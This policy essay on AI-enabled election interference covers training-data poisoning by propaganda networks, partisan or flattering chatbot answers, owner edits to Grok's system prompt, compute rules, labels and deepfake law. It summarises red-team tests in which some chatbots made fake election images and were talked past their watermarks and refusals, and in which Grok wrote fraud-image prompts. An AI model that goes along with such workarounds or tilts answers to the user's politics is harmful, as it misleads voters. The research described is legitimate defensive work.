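Propagandists can feed text to a chatbot by putting it online before a developer collects training data, or by publishing pages that the chatbot will find when it searches the web for an answer. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to attract human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

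How well this works is in dispute. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. But some of its questions assumed the false story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2025 and found that only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attribute most of these cases to "data voids", subjects that few reliable sources have covered. If they are right, flooding the web works mainly on such subjects, and chatbots should be more likely to repeat a fabricated story about an obscure local candidate than one about a president.

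In a newer test for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran and compared the answers with ordinary search results. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search results did. AI search summaries did worse than the search results, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. Google and DuckDuckGo objected that few people ask such questions. That is probably true, but AI search summaries, which did worst in the test, are also the kind of product that the most voters see.

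A government that controls the press in its own language may have a more lasting influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) recounts that Waight and colleagues found material from China's state-coordinated media in training data, and showed that further training on it made models more favorable to the Chinese government. China gets this influence over foreign companies' models by controlling text, without needing chips. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that, in 21,708 trials, models framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position 16% of the time when asked in Chinese and 6% when asked in English. Taiwan, where people vote freely and read Chinese, seems the most exposed democracy.

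### Do the answers favor one side?

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 language models almost daily from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The models most often linked Trump with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and frequently linked Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Their answers also changed when a question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat".

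Reporters and researchers have often described chatbots as left-leaning, but the result depends on the test. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites one study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

Timoneda argues that a chatbot has no single slant, because its answer depends on who is asking. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The imaginary user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four of the systems behaved very differently:

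| System | Response to questions about abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT | Took a position and agreed with whoever was asking |
| Grok | Agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |
| Claude | Took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, and with almost nobody else |
| Gemma (Google) | Took no position with anyone |

A chatbot that agrees with everybody may make people surer of their views, but it shouldn't move an election in either direction. A chatbot that agrees only with conservatives might move an election in their favor. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems tested gave every kind of user the same answer.

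Chatbots will sometimes suggest whom to vote for, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* for NPR the day before the midterms. According to Bot Mutiny, four of the five chatbots that NPR tested produced lists of candidates when pressed.

### When owners change the answers

The clearest cases of an owner changing a chatbot's political answers involve Grok. In May 2025 it began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. That July, Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, as The New York Times later reported.

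Editing a chatbot's system prompt takes a few sentences and almost no computing power. Someone with the right password could do it at a company of any size, but the edit matters only if many people use the chatbot.

A new model can also change how a chatbot answers political questions. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. The average position hardly changed between the two versions, so an audit that didn't account for users' politics would have missed the shift. Cen and colleagues also detected abrupt changes in several models' answers during the 2024 campaign that no announced update explained, though most were mild.

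Other owners have adjusted their models' politics more openly. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models leaned left and advertised its new model's tilt as "comparable to Grok", according to The New Republic. Governments also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025, President Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality", and Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Politicians who can threaten a company's contracts might be able to get its chatbot slanted in their favor without owning it.

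### How many votes could a slant move?

A slant can affect people even if the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. In 2024 Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with ordinary models that had no instructions to persuade. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, equivalent to about 2% switching sides. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the slant may not explain all of the change. Jillian Fisher and colleagues ran a randomized test with about 300 Democrats and Republicans. Those who talked to a chatbot with a hidden left-wing or right-wing slant shifted their opinions toward it, even when it went against their own party.

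The earlier example had 5 million voters and a 1-point margin. If 8% of those voters consult chatbots, that is 400,000 people. If slanted answers make 3% of them switch and 40% of the effect lasts, 4,800 votes change and the margin moves by about 0.2 points. To reverse the result, one chatbot user in 16 would have to switch for good. AI search summaries might reach 2 million of the voters, so one in 80 switching would be enough. But a few lines above the search results probably persuade much less than a conversation does.

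These calculations assume that every chatbot has the same slant, and a single company has only some of the users. But its slant would apply in every race in the country at no extra cost, so the company wouldn't have to guess which races would be close. A shift of 0.2 points would have been far more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000. The effect could also be larger in a crowded primary. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a California Democrat who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor.

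### Has any company tried?

There is no public evidence that a company has slanted its chatbot to change an election result. The Grok episodes come closest, since Musk had spent over $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024. But they happened more than a year before the midterms, and Musk described his change as correcting a bad answer. The episodes show that an owner can change a chatbot's politics overnight and is sometimes willing to, but they don't show that the aim was to win votes.

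AI executives have a stake in who wins elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8 million against Alex Bores when he ran for Congress, according to Xinhua. Bores had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. That spending was lawful and public. Secretly slanting a chatbot would be riskier for a company, because employees could leak it and users in the other party could leave.

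Outsiders would probably notice a crude slant, because anyone can send a chatbot the same questions every day, as Cen and colleagues did. A slant would be harder to detect if it appeared only for wavering voters in a few states, or only in conversations with people whose views the chatbot had learned over months. Timoneda's scripted users can uncover some of this targeting, but only the company can see the answers real voters get.

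## Would limits on access to models or computing power reduce the threat?

Governments and companies can try to stop AI-enabled interference when someone trains a model, rents chips to run it, asks it for a fake, or posts the result. Proposals to regulate AI through computing power concentrate on training, because that takes the most chips. Generating propaganda takes very few, so most of these proposals would hardly affect it.

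### Training thresholds

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the case for regulating computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Because chips are physical objects, governments can count them, restrict their sale and find the large data centers that house them. A few companies also dominate several steps of chip production. A government could therefore find out who is able to train the most powerful models, and cut off computing power to developers who break the rules.

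Some laws already use training compute this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's code of practice for developers lists "harmful manipulation" of large populations as one of those risks.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in a law passed later that year. The law covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would rarely apply to propaganda.

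| Activity or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| A million conversations with voters, small model | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| One long AI hacking run against each of 10,000 election offices | 7 × 10²² |
| Training a model with 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10²³ |
| **EU threshold** | 10²⁵ |
| A different 30-second video for each of 5 million voters | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| **California threshold** | 10²⁶ |

Someone running the small model could hold about 500 billion conversations before using 10²⁶ FLOP. Training that model takes only 7% of the EU threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would then regulate many start-ups and university labs, and people would still have the copies they already downloaded.

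Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance works less well on small deployments, especially once a model's files are public. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200, using a single chip. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing.

### Chip exports and identity checks

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it later relaxed the rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. Such controls can't stop a propaganda operation that needs one chip for a week. Sastry and colleagues note that buyers have tried to get around the controls by smuggling chips, using chips that the rules don't cover, or renting computing power remotely.

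Export controls might still make foreign models a little less persuasive. If they left a Chinese developer with a tenth of the training compute it would otherwise have had, the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues measured implies that its models would be about 1.6 percentage points less persuasive. That effect is too small to justify the controls on election grounds.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach, in which companies that rent out computing power verify their customers' identities, record how much they use, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already run similar checks to prevent money laundering. Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order a year later.

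The proposed limits on computing power target very large customers. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost at least $100 million, while a million conversations with a small model cost about $530. To catch propagandists who spend so little, cloud companies would have to investigate nearly everyone who rents a chip.

Computing providers wouldn't learn much by monitoring their customers. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and can probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running one, but finding out more usually requires access to the customer's code and data. Without that access, a chatbot that spreads lies about a candidate would look the same to the provider as one that answers shoppers' questions.

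Customer records could be more useful for investigating interference after it happens. If investigators traced a network of fake accounts to a rented server, a provider that knew its customers could tell them who had paid for it. But Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because customers will otherwise move to places with weaker rules. A Russian operator could rent from a Russian provider or use a computer in its own office.

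### Where compute rules could still help

Compute rules could help more against hacking, because the attacker needs a model that is good enough at hacking, and only a few developers can train one. Training thresholds identify those developers, and regulators could then require them to test how well a model hacks, guard its files against theft, and give defenders access first. Thresholds would not help detect the attack itself. Even one long run against each of 10,000 election offices would stay far below any threshold, so a cloud provider would have no special reason to look at it.

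Limits on access to models or computing power would delay the threat. Sastry and colleagues point out that the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability falls every year, so an ability that only three companies have today will eventually reach everyone. They suggest using the delay to build defenses with the most powerful models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which the company offered registered voting-machine manufacturers and state election authorities free access to models that can find weaknesses in their systems. The offer will help only if election offices can install the fixes quickly, which certification rules often prevent.

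A cloud provider would also notice an operation that made a different video for each voter. If a 30-second video takes three hours on one chip, making 5 million of them would take about 20,000 chips for a month and cost around $45 million. But operators don't have much reason to try, because tailoring messages to individuals adds little. A swarm of 10 million fake accounts would need only one or two thousand chips, even with a model that uses 35 billion parameters. Social media companies would probably notice the new accounts long before a cloud provider noticed the chips.

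### What chatbots refuse to do

Companies that host their own models have more control than cloud providers do, because they can read the requests. They train their models to refuse some requests, and they scan for suspicious activity and close accounts. The Brennan Center tested the refusals between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

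The researchers first posed as people who believed false claims about elections, borrowing details from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They asked six chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass voting by noncitizens and similar stories. All six rejected every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. They often praised the user's patriotism and then gave the facts. This surprised Norden, who had expected the chatbots to give in because they tend to agree with their users.

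Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. In one example Ahmed gives, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

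The chatbots did much worse when the researchers asked for 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator to produce false evidence of fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them, with a note that its list of disallowed activities didn't include election disinformation. Every image, video and audio tool the researchers then tried produced some convincing fakes. One was a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and another showed someone stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box.

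Some refusals were easy to get around. A slower, more careful version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark calling it fictional, but the fast version removed the watermark on request. When Runway, a video and image tool, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, the researchers gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back.

Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, and some said a fake showed a real event or credited it to a photographer. A voter who uses a chatbot to check a suspicious picture could therefore become more convinced that it is real.

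The center repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that OpenAI was the only one of the six companies to have made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons. Meta's chatbot produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, though an invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

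Other tests also found weak refusals. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four popular image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. NewsGuard gave a newer Google tool 30 false claims that had circulated in late 2025, and the tool illustrated all 30 on the first attempt. These figures give no sign that image generators became stricter as they became more realistic, though they don't prove that refusals got weaker, because the two groups used different prompts and tools.

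All these tests measure how many fakes researchers could make, not how many voters believed them. Refusals mainly stop people who won't make an effort to get around them. They may still prevent many fakes, because such people include prominent politicians. Governor Abbott's altered picture of Talarico, for example, seems to have come from Google's AI.

### What companies did for the midterms

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared AI companies' election plans in June. OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged to direct voters to information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with election officials. OpenAI prohibited mass-produced messages for or against a candidate and accepted no political ads, but it let campaigns use ChatGPT for internal briefings and everyday writing. Meta's published plan covered its social networks but not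 its AI models. Microsoft had apparently published nothing new, and Musk's xAI had no clear election policy.

On October 20, two weeks before the election, OpenAI announced its switch to cartoons for images that show election interference or might discourage people from voting. This seems a sensible compromise, because a cartoon of ballot stuffing can still make a political point but cannot serve as evidence. The leading AI companies ran war rooms on Election Day, as Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*.

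These measures are voluntary, so companies can drop them when politics change. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to work against deceptive AI in that year's elections. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seems to have disappeared and that the companies no longer report on their progress. Bernard notes that the companies face accusations of bias against conservatives, which makes any election measure politically risky for them.

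### Moving to open-weight models

A company's rules apply only to its own models. A campaign that can't use ChatGPT to send mass messages can look for a more permissive service, and a covert operator can download an open-weight model, as the Russian network CopyCop did. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi also went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help.

Bans can also make operations harder to detect. If a ban drives an operator from OpenAI's models to an open-weight model, OpenAI can no longer read the operator's prompts. An operation might be easier to stop in the long run if investigators watched it for a while before closing its accounts.

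Even so, bans are probably worthwhile. Operators lose time when they have to switch tools, and many have preferred to stay with ChatGPT. Bans also hurt small, unskilled operators most, and these operators benefit most from AI.

Governments could go further and restrict the release of new open-weight models. This would come too late to defend against propaganda, because people already have models good enough to produce it. The case for restrictions is stronger with hacking, because each new release could give attackers a new ability. But defenders and independent researchers use the same releases, and a ban in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere.

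### Controls on distribution

Covert operations can already produce plenty of text but struggle to reach readers, so the most promising place to stop them is on the platforms. Platforms can remove fake accounts, slow the spread of a false story or attach a correction. By October 26, 2026, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes. X accounted for 57% of the appearances, and 17 of the claims started there. These figures may partly reflect that X is easier to search than private groups, and not all the claims involved AI. But if the pattern is even roughly right, X's decisions affect more of the problem than any limit on chips would.

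American platforms were doing less of this work than before. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking program and rely on notes written by users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, reviewed six platforms and found that they had shifted some election oversight from professionals to automated systems and users. It also found that companies disclose little about how their AI features work, and that no American framework requires them to.

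The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. In December 2024 the European Commission used it to open an investigation of TikTok over Romania's annulled vote. The law applies whether or not an influence campaign used AI, which is an advantage because the Romanian campaign could have run without AI.

### Provenance marks

Platforms could act faster if they knew which files AI had made. Developers mark their output in two main ways. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record to the file, which shows where the file came from and makes later tampering detectable. SynthID, developed by Google, changes the image itself in ways that people can't see but a detector can. A screenshot removes the C2PA record but may not remove SynthID's pattern. OpenAI now uses both, but says on the help page for its checking tool that a determined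 person can remove them.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't looking for this data. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini had improved because it read the data, but that one company's tool can't necessarily read another company's data.

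A mark proves that AI made an image, but an unmarked image could be either a real photograph or the output of an open-weight model whose user switched the marking off. Voters who get used to seeing marks might trust unmarked fakes more. Marks may be more useful for authentic material. Some cameras can already sign their photographs, and a journalist with a signed recording could more easily answer a politician who calls it a deepfake.

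### Do AI labels change what people believe?

Marks that only a machine can read don't help voters unless someone turns them into a visible label. In 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested such labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. Every label made people less likely to believe the claim accompanying the image. Labeling an image only as AI-generated did little to reduce people's willingness to share it, while warning that it could mislead did more.

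Labeling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies and told some of them that an AI was the author. Nearly 95% of those who saw an authorship label believed it, but the messages were just as persuasive, moving opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labels can help against deepfakes, because a picture of ballot stuffing is worthless as evidence if it is fake. But they will do little about persuasive chatbots, because a good argument for a policy is equally good whoever wrote it.

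A deepfake can keep some of its influence even after viewers are warned that it is fake. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed a warning that it was fake. This supports Cailin O'Connor's suspicion that the Talarico ads could have done damage without fooling anyone.

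Labels can also hurt the candidate who uses them. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates. Some of the ads carried the AI labels that Michigan or Florida requires. The labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate behind the ad, especially for attack ads.

Voters who dislike deepfake attacks will welcome this penalty, but it also gives sponsors a reason to leave the notice off wherever the law allows. That may help explain why most of the AI ads detected in the midterms had no notice. A label can also penalize someone who used AI for a harmless background shot, while covert operators avoid the penalty by ignoring the rule.

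### Deepfake laws in court

Laws that go beyond labels have run into problems under the First Amendment, which protects satire and much false speech. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a parody ad by Christopher Kohls in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her qualifications. That September, California passed two laws on election deepfakes. One let people sue over deceptive fakes and required even parodies to carry a notice in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. Kohls argued that the notice would fill his screen.

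A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of that law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down the other law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because a federal statute generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Both rulings came from one trial judge, so they don't bind courts elsewhere. Many other states still have election deepfake laws in force, though challengers can make the same arguments against them.

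Narrower laws are more likely to survive a court challenge. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court indicated that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote. A law against falsely announcing that a polling place has closed would therefore be easier to defend than one against fabricating a candidate's statements. Rules for particular channels can also work, as when federal regulators fined Steven Kramer under existing rules for telephone calls.

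Congress has considered the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would prohibit people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made material about federal candidates. OpenAI supports it, but Bernard observes that it seems to place no burden on the companies whose models make the fakes. The bill would also face the same constitutional objections as California's law, and American prosecutors could rarely enforce it against someone in St. Petersburg, Russia.

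### Speech, privacy and concentrated control

Civil libertarians object that every control strict enough to stop propaganda would also stop legitimate politics. A chatbot can't determine whether a requested picture of armed men at a polling place is for a disinformation campaign or a novel. Companies can reduce the harm to speech by changing what they supply instead of refusing, as OpenAI did with cartoons. Legislators can limit bans to realistic fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and exempt satire without conditions. These changes would leave attack ads like the Talarico series mostly legal, but protecting political speech probably requires that.

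The privacy objection is harder to answer. Monitoring for propaganda means a company scans people's conversations, including those about politics. Sastry and colleagues propose to protect privacy by limiting compute rules to industrial-scale users and giving regulators only the information they need. That works for training runs costing $100 million, but it can't work for an operation that fits on one chip, because finding it would require watching millions of small users.

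Limits on access would also give more power to the companies that still have it. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance. If governments restricted open-weight models, more voters and campaigns would have to rely on a few commercial chatbots, whose owners can quickly change the political slant of their answers. Rules meant to stop small propagandists could therefore leave the public more exposed to propaganda from these much larger companies.

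Defenders of limits can reply that large companies are at least easy to find and regulate. Governments could require them to publish their chatbots' system prompts, record changes to them, and let outside researchers test the answers that different kinds of voters receive. xAI already publishes Grok's prompts, which appears to be how the Brennan Center's researchers worked out why Grok treated election disinformation as allowed. Such rules would not affect an 8-billion-parameter model on somebody's laptop, but that model would not have the hundreds of millions of users that a large company's chatbot can have.
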